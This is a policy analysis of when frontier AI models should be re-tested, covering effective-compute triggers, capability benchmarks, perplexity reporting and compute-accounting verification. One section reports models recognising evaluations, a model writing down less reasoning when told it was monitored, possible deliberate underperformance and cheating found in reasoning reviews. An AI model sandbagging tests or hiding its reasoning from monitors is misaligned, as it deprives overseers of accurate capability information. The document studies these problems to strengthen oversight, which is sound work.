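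The current policy still uses effective compute to define accelerating progress. In Anthropic's example, 3x growth in compute and 3x growth in algorithmic efficiency make a 9x "effective scaleup" in a normal year, so doubling the pace would mean 81x a year. Effective compute would then grow ninefold in six months, more than twice the growth that called for new tests under the old policy. If Anthropic used the full six months between Risk Reports, it would depend on the extra analyses to catch that growth in time.

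OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for measuring capabilities during development and before deployment, using tests that can keep up with frequent releases, plus occasional deeper checks. OpenAI says that advances in reasoning can "unlock new capabilities without as much training" as before. A trigger based only on pre-training compute would miss those gains. The *Preparedness Framework* does not depend on legal compute thresholds, which OpenAI covers separately in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

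Google DeepMind has also developed triggers based on what a model can do. The second version of its Frontier Safety Framework refers to an "alert threshold" that flags models, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes new capability levels that trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. The industry was moving this way by February 2025, when the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds were the most common kind in such policies. The Forum considered raw compute thresholds "at best" an initial filter.

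These choices also affect regulation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, credits company frameworks with providing a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. California holds large developers to frameworks they write themselves, so a company that replaces a number in its framework with its own judgement also changes what the state can hold it to.

### Estimating the efficiency term

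A regulator who wants to bring back the measure has to say how developers should estimate A. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as the performance improvement that would come from training the baseline model with K times as much compute. Developers can estimate K in several ways.

The most direct way to measure A is to train models of several sizes with both the old and new methods and plot loss against compute for each. If the new methods reach a certain loss with 10²⁴ FLOP and the old ones need 4 × 10²⁴, A is 4 at that loss. The comparison is expensive for large models, because in this example the developer would have to use four times the new model's compute on methods it has already abandoned.

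Developers can instead fit a scaling law to small runs and extrapolate. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^(−0.093), the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small transformers. For two models trained with equal compute,

A = (old loss ÷ new loss)^(1 ÷ 0.093)

where both losses exclude the part that training cannot remove. If the new loss is 12% lower, A is about 4. If it is 10% lower, A is 3.1, and if it is 14% lower, A is 5.1. A small error in the loss can therefore decide whether a 4x trigger fires. The developer also has to estimate how much of the loss training cannot remove, and the gain may differ between small runs and large ones.

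Benchmark scores have the advantage of including what happens after pre-training. On the scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a gain of ΔK points at unchanged compute corresponds to

A = e^(ΔK ÷ k)

where k is how much capability rises with extra compute. Take a new model that scores 0.2 points higher than the last. With the k of the Llama 2 models, 0.20, A is 2.7 and a 4x trigger does not fire. With the k of the Llama 3.1 models, 0.12, A is 5.3 and it does. The scores are the same in both cases.

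Someone without access to the developer's data could use a published annual rate of algorithmic progress, but the result would be even less certain. Over six months, 3x a year compounds to 1.7x and 60x a year to 7.7x. If the developer has not changed its training compute, the same model would be well below the 4x threshold at the first rate and well above it at the second. Ho's best guess for Epoch AI is 10x a year, which compounds to 3.2x over six months, with an 80% interval of 1.4x to 7.1x. Even the estimates of frontier progress, which are the relevant ones for a leading developer's next model, are too uncertain to determine whether a particular model needs new tests.

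### Smaller models trained for longer

A rule also has to define A so that it covers how a developer divides compute between model size and training data. For a given amount of compute, loss is lowest at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often train a smaller model on more data than this, because smaller models cost less to run.

Consider three models trained with the same methods:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Effective compute, judged by performance |
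|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1x |
| 33 billion | 18 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 1x |
| 300 billion | 6 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9x |

The 33-billion-parameter model uses three times the compute of the 100-billion-parameter model and performs about as well. The largest model uses three times the compute of the 33-billion-parameter model and performs much better. A developer who compared each model with the previous one, and counted only architecture changes as algorithmic progress, would record two 3x increases in effective compute. Neither would set off a 4x trigger, although the second raised performance as much as a 9x increase in well-balanced compute would.

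Anthropic's definition avoids this because it depends on performance. Under that definition, the 33-billion-parameter model has an A of one third because it used its compute less efficiently than the baseline. But researchers also use "effective compute" for the narrower calculation, so a rule that didn't define the term would let the developer choose which meaning to apply.

The developer should also always compare a new model with the last model it fully tested. If the developer never tested the 33-billion-parameter model, the largest model is 9x above the baseline by either calculation, and the trigger fires.

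### The Claude 3.5 Sonnet case

The best-known example of the 4x trigger in use is Anthropic's release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. In an internal coding evaluation, the model had to fix a bug or add a missing feature in an existing codebase, given a description of the problem. It solved 64% of the problems, while Claude 3 Opus, the company's strongest model until then, had solved 38%. Anthropic nevertheless stated that the new model did not reach the 4x increase in effective compute at which its policy required the full set of tests.

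Critics thought such a large gain on a realistic test should have led to a full evaluation, and that 4x might be too wide an interval. Coding ability matters for two of the risks that concerned Anthropic: AI systems acting without supervision and AI systems doing AI research. The case shows that a model can improve a lot at an important skill while its overall effective compute stays below the 4x threshold.

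The rise in the score from 38% to 64% does not show that Anthropic miscalculated. The measure concerned the pre-trained model, and some of the gain may have come from later training. Coding may also have improved more than other skills. A score near the middle of a test's range can rise a lot after a modest gain in ability, so the rise does not by itself imply a fourfold increase in effective compute. Because Anthropic did not publish the calculation, outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations apply.

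No dangerous model escaped testing either. Anthropic's updates page lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models for which the company published an overview of its capability assessments. The policy in force at the time also required tests every three months, regardless of effective compute.

One critic suggested that Anthropic predict scores on its dangerous-capability tests, and reconsider both the prediction method and the 4x interval if a model beat a prediction by 10% or more. A regulator could require this without much added burden. Comparing the predictions with the scores would show whether a developer's effective-compute figure predicts dangerous capabilities. Nobody could judge this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

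### One number for several skills

Better methods do not improve every skill equally. More training on code may improve a model's programming a lot but its biology very little, so the same model can have a high A for programming and a low A for biology. Anthropic planned to deal with this by measuring effective compute on a weighted collection of data relevant to dangerous capabilities, such as coding and science.

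The weights can then determine whether a new test is required. Suppose a new model uses the same training compute as the last one, but its methods are 10 times as efficient for coding and 1.5 times as efficient for biology. With equal weights, the geometric mean is 3.9x, just under the 4x threshold. With 60% of the weight on coding, it is 4.7x, which is over the threshold. Both averages understate the coding gain, which is far above 4x.

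A developer could instead calculate a separate figure for each skill and test whenever any of them reaches 4x. OpenAI's 2023 framework used similar reasoning for its risk levels, requiring action when any one category increased, because capabilities in different areas may improve at different rates. Separate figures would cause more false alarms through chance errors, and some skills have too little suitable data for a reliable loss curve. But a false alarm in one skill would only require retesting that skill.

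Hooker argues that loss is a poor guide to when a particular dangerous ability will appear, and this objection applies even to a separate effective-compute figure for each skill. Effective compute can help in deciding when to test for such an ability, but only the test can show whether the model has it.

### Why a rough measure is still better than raw compute

Developers can count raw compute to within a factor of about 1.4, but a trigger based on it still depends on an estimate of A. Using raw compute amounts to assuming that A is always 1, meaning that methods never improve, and every central estimate of algorithmic progress contradicts that. If the true value of A is 4, any estimate between 1 and 16 is closer to it in proportional terms than an estimate of 1.

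Errors in estimating A also have limited and unequal consequences. A developer that overestimates A runs a round of tests earlier than necessary, while one that underestimates it may use or release a model whose last test result no longer applies. A rule can account for this by requiring developers to report a range for A and to test when the upper end reaches the testing threshold. A developer that put A between 2 and 6 would then have to test at once or narrow the range by measuring better.

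A more serious objection is that developers calculate A themselves and have a commercial reason to keep it low, whereas outsiders can check raw compute to some extent. For re-testing, the regulator can demand the loss curves, the weights and the size of the test runs behind the figure. This defence does not extend to entry thresholds, where a new developer may have no tested model to use as a baseline.

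Effective compute is also available earlier than most test results, because developers can follow loss while a model is still training. If Anthropic had a model that needed stronger security than the company could yet provide, it planned to track the next model's effective compute during pre-training and pause once it matched the existing model's. Such a trigger can fire before the new model is finished, while the developer still has time to prepare the tests and improve its security.

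## Using measured capabilities to decide when to test

Effective compute only predicts what a model can do. A capability-based trigger is based on test results, so it counts a gain whether it came from more compute, better data, fine-tuning or better prompting. Developers use a quick test to decide whether to run a more demanding one, so that they don't have to run the full tests just to find out whether a model is due for them.

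### Screening before a full evaluation

A rule of this kind needs a capability of concern, a related screening test that is easy to run, a score on that test that triggers a full evaluation, and a maximum time between full evaluations.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes tests that take very different amounts of effort. Comparing a new model with older ones on automated benchmarks takes days. Developers can also check whether a model has a skill that would remove an obstacle to an attack, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. For a model near a dangerous level, this check takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. In the most realistic tests, novices work through a simulated attack, some with the model's help and some without. These studies take so much effort that the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for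 every model.

*Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, METR's template for developers behind the frontier, uses simple benchmarks as a trigger because they are the kind of test that takes the least effort. The developer runs them repeatedly on its most advanced models during development and before release. Stricter measures take effect if a model exceeds the threshold score for general capability or for a particular hazard, or if the developer trained it on an unusual amount of biological data. The threshold scores are deliberately low because simple benchmarks only roughly measure dangerous skills.

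The screening score that triggers a full evaluation may have to be well below the score considered dangerous. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that specialists score 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and the regulator considers a model at that level dangerous. Better prompting and tools might add 10 points to the score found in screening, and the developer's models might gain another 10 before the next screening. The regulator should then require a full evaluation at 40%. If automated research doubled the gain between screenings, the regulator would have to lower the threshold to 30%, or the developer would have to screen twice as often.

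A low screening score brings in more harmless models, but evaluating one of those costs much less than missing a dangerous one.

The maximum interval covers abilities that the screening test doesn't measure. *The current state of RSPs*, a commentary on company safety policies, describes evaluations at least every six months for weapons-related, cyber and AI research capabilities. The interval should apply even if the developer hasn't changed the model. People often find better prompts and tools soon after a release, so an old result can understate what the model can now do.

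### Three kinds of threshold

Suppose again that a developer's methods become four times as efficient while its training compute stays the same. Whether a capability-based trigger fires depends on which skills improve and whether the gains continue.

| What the new methods improve | Biology threshold | Threshold on a general index | Threshold on the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All skills, once | Fires if the biology score passes the set level | Fires if the model has gained enough since the last full evaluation | Does not fire, because one jump is not a sustained rate |
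| Biology only | Fires if the biology score passes the set level | Probably does not fire | Does not fire |
| Coding and mathematics, in one model after another | Does not fire | Fires repeatedly | Fires after several models |

A domain threshold is the most closely tied to a particular harm, but it covers only harms that someone has thought to list. Common domains are biology, cyberattacks and AI research. Developers compare models with specialists on virology problems, test the models on hacking exercises, or give them research engineering tasks that human experts have also done.

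The ability to do AI research is especially hard to test. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Their update to METR's tests added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A model could therefore cross a threshold based only on coding well before it can direct research. That is acceptable for a trigger that only calls for more tests, but the full evaluation would have to test judgement.

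### The ECI as a trigger

A general index can detect broad gains without a list of dangers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Because an index like this rates models on test results rather than compute, it would have applied to DeepSeek-V3 despite the model's low training compute. But it could easily miss a model that improved only in biology, because most of the benchmarks test other things.

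*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, November 2026) uses the ECI to trigger a different duty. It proposes that AI companies commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 points. The number comes from a comparison with nuclear accidents. GPT-6 Astra, with 169 points, was the strongest public model at the time of a hack that ptd estimates did $3–6 billion of damage, while the worst nuclear disaster cost about $700 billion. ptd assumes that every 5 points double the danger, because a doubling of METR's time horizon used to correspond to 5 points. Going from about $5 billion to $700 billion takes roughly seven doublings, or 36 points, which added to 169 gives 205.

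ptd admits that this is heavily simplified, and the assumption about danger has little behind it. As a trigger for testing, 205 would also be much too late. METR's time horizon has doubled about every four months, which corresponds to 15 points a year. At that rate, developers would take almost two and a half years to get from 169 to 205, or a little over a year at twice the pace. A rule with no other trigger would require no tests in the meantime. ptd also cites a forecast that places AI better than top human experts at 210, only one doubling later.

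A testing rule should instead measure the gain in capabilities since the last full evaluation. If it required new tests after every 5-point gain, they would be due about every four months when capabilities rise 15 points a year and every two months when they rise 30. A fourfold gain in efficiency would probably trigger them, since it equals about 6 to 8 points if 15 points correspond to the 12x to 35x yearly growth in effective compute that Anthropic estimated. This conversion is rough because the two growth figures cover different years.

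The rule would also have to specify which edition of the index counts. Epoch AI's page for GPT-6 Astra listed 167 points in September 2026, while ptd cites the same page for 169 in November. Two points are about seven weeks of progress at 15 points a year. The regulator can avoid most of this problem by scoring the old and new models with the same edition.

### Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress

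Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for how fast the company's models improve. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when two conditions hold. First, Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating the research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

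To tell whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, a regulator needs a capability scale on which each point represents the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no such scale exists. A small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in real ability, or the opposite. Lewis accepts that benchmarks usually put models in roughly the right order, which is enough for a threshold set at a fixed capability level but not for one based on pace.

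The best attempt so far to measure a developer's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had eleven weeks of access to the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval includes values on both sides of 2, so the data alone don't show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, though Cotra thinks the evidence shows that it has. A legal threshold would have to specify whether the lower end, the middle or the upper end of such an interval counts.

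The result also depends on the earlier period used for comparison. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a developer now gains 30 points a year, that is twice an earlier pace of 15 but only 1.7 times an earlier pace of 18. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* raises a similar doubt, because the measures on which it found acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics.

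A regulator who looked only at released models could miss the acceleration. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration became clear only when METR added Anthropic's unreleased models, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Developers would therefore have to report scores for models they use internally.

A pace threshold is too slow and uncertain for deciding whether a particular model needs testing, and is more useful for setting the maximum interval between tests. If a developer's models improve twice as fast, the interval should be half as long. For this purpose, the regulator can drop Anthropic's condition about the cause of the speed-up, because test results go out of date just as quickly if it comes from more chips.

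The condition matters more if the consequences are more serious. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose using thresholds for automated research to decide when to push companies to move resources away from the riskiest research. An error in that decision would burden a company much more than an extra round of tests would.

According to Zvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed tracking perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (lower is better). Developers can track it during pre-training, before a model can do well on ordinary benchmarks. The trend in pre-training perplexity would reflect improvements in training methods even if compute stayed the same, but it would miss gains from later reinforcement learning, better tools and longer reasoning.

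### How the test set-up changes the score

METR's time horizon shows what happens when models become too capable for a test to measure. In March 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR called this "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks", in a statement quoted in Zvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, and considered values above 16 hours unreliable. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). A re-test trigger set at 32 hours would have been useless with that set of tasks. METR's November update added much longer tasks, so the 16-hour limit applies to the older set.

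One way to keep using an old test is to require a higher success rate. At 80%, the same model's horizon was under four hours, well within the range that METR could measure. But a high success rate is less relevant to some risks, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may need the model to succeed only once.

Longer tasks are expensive to prepare because people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost over $1 million.

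Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people affect a fixed time-horizon threshold more than they affect the trend in horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results with more realistic uncertainty about these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the times were consistently too high or too low, the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The true horizon for a model estimated at 16 hours could then be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. If horizons double every four months, a trigger set at a fixed horizon could fire almost five months early or late.

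Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages the model's memory. Suppose a model scores 60% with a standard harness and 95% with one its developer designed to help it keep track of long tasks. A trigger at 80% would fire only with the developer's harness. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models, but the higher score is usually the right one for a safety trigger because users can also choose the better software.

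In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, studied how much scores depend on the computation a model can use during a test. AISI ran leading models on tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare, and raised the number of tokens each model could use on a task. A model could use more tokens for one long attempt, with time to find and fix mistakes, or for several shorter attempts.

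About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took as many as 50 million. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. On a healthcare benchmark, however, every model stopped improving within its usual limit, probably because extra work helps most when a model can check the result, for example by running code.

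AISI also estimated the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time. For the best current models, this length rose from about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. The trend among models from the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger limit. A regulator who compared an old trend at the small limit with a recent one at the large limit could mistake much of the difference between the trends for faster progress.

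This makes it harder to screen models with little compute, because such screening relies partly on a low token limit. The number of tokens a task needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's tests, no model completed a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours when the limit was below 30 million tokens.

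A developer could screen every model on many short tasks with a low token limit and on a few hard tasks with a high one. If the score on the hard tasks is still rising when the model reaches the limit, the developer has found only a lower bound on the model's capability, so the rule should require a full evaluation.

Some critics think benchmarks overstate what models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from OpenAI and Google show models completing much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on METR's chart suggest. If this is right, a benchmark trigger will often fire too early. Overstating capabilities is a serious problem for a forecast, but it matters much less for a trigger whose only immediate consequence is another test.

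### Capabilities that a test can miss

A model may score badly because of poor elicitation, meaning that the testers have not found how to get its best performance. For example, a model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may fail a biology test that it could otherwise pass, and someone who gets around the refusals could still use that capability. A trigger based on the public version's scores would therefore partly measure how well its safeguards work. The Frontier Model Forum describes good practice as testing versions with fewer refusals, sometimes with extra fine-tuning on the dangerous skill, and giving them the tools that a real attacker would have.

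A model that recognises a test could also deliberately score just below a threshold. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. This does not show that Astra hid any skills, since a model can recognise a test and still do its best.

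METR checked whether GPT-5 was strategically underperforming, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). An automated review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that this was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading. Reviewing reasoning becomes a weaker check if models write down less of it when they know someone will read it.

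The rule should also require a closer look when a score is unexpectedly low. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a low score can point to a faulty test or deliberate underperformance. Developers can use effective compute to predict a model's score, then compare the prediction with the result. If a model has four times the effective compute of its predecessor but does no better on any dangerous skill, the developer should have to find out why.

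### Whether to rely on capability or compute

The Frontier Model Forum prefers capability thresholds as a compromise. Ideally, a rule would use the probability and size of the harm directly, as aviation regulators do when they limit the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. But nobody has enough experience with severe AI accidents to estimate either reliably. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk and are more closely related to it than compute is.

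Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a capability test covers only what its designers thought to look for. LawAI expects more capable models to have dangerous abilities not yet seen in existing ones. A compute threshold can at least require a broad examination of a large new model, even if nobody has identified the danger in advance. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could also pose significant risks, and expect other regulations to address part of this problem. That answer is weaker if automated research makes such models common.

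Compute also has a timing advantage, because a developer can measure a capability only once there is a model to test. Developers can reduce the delay by testing unfinished models. Under METR's template, they also fit scaling laws to predict how much compute a model would need to exceed the set scores. These predictions are uncertain, and early versions of a model can be poor guides to the finished one.

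Capability scores would also be easier to dispute in court than compute estimates. A developer could object to the choice of questions, the harness, the token limit, the elicitation or the comparison with human experts. A developer could challenge compute estimates too, but usually on fewer grounds. A regulator can prevent some disputes by specifying the test version, the token limit and who runs the test. It should keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, because developers could otherwise train their models on them.

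Even developers that prefer capability thresholds use compute to decide what to test. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers exempt models trained with fewer than a certain number of FLOP from full assessments, unless a model has specialised abilities, for example because its training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. When they choose which training runs to examine, they also consider whether new methods produce more capable models from the same compute. Developers can do this because they know about every model they train, while a regulator first has to learn that a model exists.

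## Checking algorithmic progress from outside the developer

A regulator can check a developer's compute figures against physical evidence. A training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 104,000 H100 chips for 90 days if they ran at half their rated speed. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site needs about 145 megawatts. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists operations per second, memory and the connections between devices among the things inspectors could measure.

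Better training methods may leave no evidence visible from outside the developer. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 3.7-fold saving in compute to training smaller models on more data. A developer can make that change by editing a couple of numbers in a settings file, without changing the chips, power use or running time. Finding an improvement can take a lot of compute for experiments, but the experiments use the same amount of electricity whether they succeed or fail.

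Outsiders therefore have to infer the gain from other evidence, and they have to guess less if the developer gives them more access.

### Estimates from released models

Anyone can make a rough estimate of algorithmic progress from a released model. An observer tests the model, works out how much compute older methods would have needed for the same scores, and divides that by an estimate of the model's training compute. If older methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP and the observer thinks the model took 2 × 10²⁵, the estimated efficiency gain is 5×. But if the training compute estimate could be wrong by a factor of 3 either way, the true gain could be anywhere from 1.7× to 15×. A factor of 3 is a year of progress if efficiency improves 3× a year, or nearly six months if it improves 10× a year.

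Comparing two models from the same developer helps if the observer has misjudged both by the same factor, because the errors cancel. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the comparison grows to a factor of about 4.7. If automated research doubles the pace of progress from 3× to 9× a year, the new trend would take about 17 months to pull ahead of the old one by that factor, and by then a threshold with a tenfold margin would already have failed. Averaging over many models reduces the error, but waiting for developers to release them takes time.

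Most of this error comes from missing information about compute. Meta and DeepSeek published the parameter and training token counts of the two models compared earlier, so anyone can calculate their training compute. Leading developers of closed models generally publish neither figure, and few closed models of 2026 have a public compute estimate based on more than indirect clues. For these closed models, the error may be larger than a factor of 3.

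Outsiders also can't test models that a developer keeps to itself. The Indian Express reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Those models made Anthropic's acceleration clear. Well-informed outsiders had expected much less. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15× to 1.3× for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

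Estimates from released models are most useful for reviewing an entry threshold, which depends on what many developers can do over a year or more. They are too slow and imprecise for a regulator to use in deciding whether one developer's newest model needs testing.

### Reports and shared metrics

A regulator could instead require developers to report how fast their methods are improving and how much of the research AI systems do. Fist and colleagues argue that the best information on automated research stays inside companies, and that more transparency would reveal how much each company automates, how it manages the risks and what has gone wrong. The think tank IFP proposes thresholds for automated research that would require similar information.

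Figures from the same company can differ widely depending on what they measure. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Anthropic had earlier reported that contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as before AI. In a note on METR's website, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions, this increase implied that coding agents made individual researchers more than twice as productive. METR's own estimate of the overall speed-up was 1.9×.

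These figures are compatible, because a researcher can write code much faster and still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers. If a regulator had used the 12× figure as the speed-up in algorithmic progress, it would have concluded that a threshold with a tenfold margin would fail in about two months, even from a starting rate of 3× a year.

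A written report with more evidence can still be unconvincing. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The problems METR found with Anthropic's staff survey included the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI systems could do all of it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence only because it was working with Anthropic on other projects.

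Developers could also report results on a common test. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes perplexity as a shared metric and gives figures for OpenAI's own models. On the company's internal code, log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began to solve open problems in mathematics.

These figures are hard to convert into an efficiency gain. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 corresponds to a 7-fold rise in effective compute if a model could in principle predict the text perfectly. If a loss of 0.4 is unavoidable, the same fall corresponds to a 42-fold rise. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody knows how much is unavoidable. The exponent also comes from small models and different data, so neither figure is a real estimate for OpenAI.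 Because OpenAI did not publish the training compute alongside the scores, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better methods.

Companies can compare scores directly only if they use the same test text and the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft did so with OpenAI's permission. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, about the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests that companies with different tokenizers measure the error per byte of text instead of per token.

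Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores even though they came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and reasoning, which perplexity does not measure.

Perplexity is still a good figure to require in reports, as long as developers report the training compute with it. The regulator should keep the test text secret and also ask for the finished model's benchmark scores.

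### Records of how a developer divides its compute

A developer's records can show how much compute it spends on looking for better methods. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how to keep and publish such records. Under this method, the developer logs the chip type, the hours used and who started the job for every job on its chips. For research jobs, it also keeps the code and data. It then converts all chip hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100.

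AI classifiers and human reviewers next sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, known discrepancies and an estimated error. It also describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities, and an outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, 21% on serving customers, 4% on other research and 4% on checking for misuse, and leaves 7% idle. Some of the compute for customers also counts towards capabilities, because the company later trains on the results.

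Dean and Larsen designed these records to check whether companies keep a promise to slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes legal requirements on how companies allocate their compute, which would need records of this kind. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not be reliable enough if companies had a strong reason to mislead the auditor. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then, an estimate based on their analysis of what could go wrong rather than on a trial at a company.

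A 6% error is small for a rule about shares of compute but large for detecting a single training run. If the 6% refers to total compute, a company with a million H100s could have 60,000 of them wrongly classified. At half their rated speed, those chips could perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, enough to cross every legal threshold discussed so far.

The bigger limitation for measuring algorithmic progress is that the records cover the resources used for research but not its results. Two companies could each use 64% of their compute for capabilities research and publish identical disclosures, even if one had tripled the efficiency of its methods and the other had found no improvements.

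The relationship between compute and research output can also change. In another of Dean and Larsen's examples, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%. With Ho and Whitfill's weights for compute and labour, this cuts research effort by 55% if labour stays the same. An 11-fold increase in research labour would offset the cut. Dean and Larsen count the compute that runs AI researchers as capabilities compute, so adding AI labour would use some of the 20%. But a company whose models became more efficient could run more AI researchers within the same 20%.

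The records could also help a regulator monitor automated research, because each research job's record identifies the AI agent that started it, if there was one. An auditor could track the share of compute used by agent-started jobs each month. This would be more objective than a staff survey, although an agent that starts an experiment may only be carrying out a researcher's instructions.

Compute records can also help show that a data centre did not carry out a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which inspectors check a data centre's register of jobs and calculate whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a violation. Ten thousand H100s at half speed perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. If inspectors account for 95% of that, the remaining 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP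 is too little for a run at the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

Algorithmic progress weakens this assurance over time. At Scher's median catch-up rate of 16× a year, 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough in a year's time to reach a capability that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP. The inspectors would then have to account for about 99.7% of the chip-hours to give the same assurance.

Inspecting one data centre also does not show whether the developer has others it has not declared. A study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) separates the task of checking the compute of declared training runs from that of checking that there are no undeclared ones.

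### Running the old and new methods side by side

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to train models with the old and new methods under supervision and compare them. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running parts of declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, to confirm that the developer did what it declared. A regulator could use the same arrangement to measure efficiency.

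The developer would hand over two complete training recipes, one old and one new, including the code, data and settings. Supervisors would train several sizes of model with each recipe, score them on text the developer had not seen, and compare how much compute each recipe needed to reach the same score. They would also count any compute used to prepare the data. If the developer kept records like those Dean and Larsen propose, supervisors could check that it had actually used the old recipe it submitted. A poor version of that recipe would make the gain look larger, and a retuned version would make it look smaller.

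Small comparisons are practical. If the new recipe needs 10²² FLOP and the old one needs four times as much, a thousand H100s at half speed can run both in a little over a day. If the new recipe needs 10²⁴ FLOP, the same comparison takes almost four months, and the new recipe's run is still 1/400 the size of the largest runs assumed earlier for 2026.

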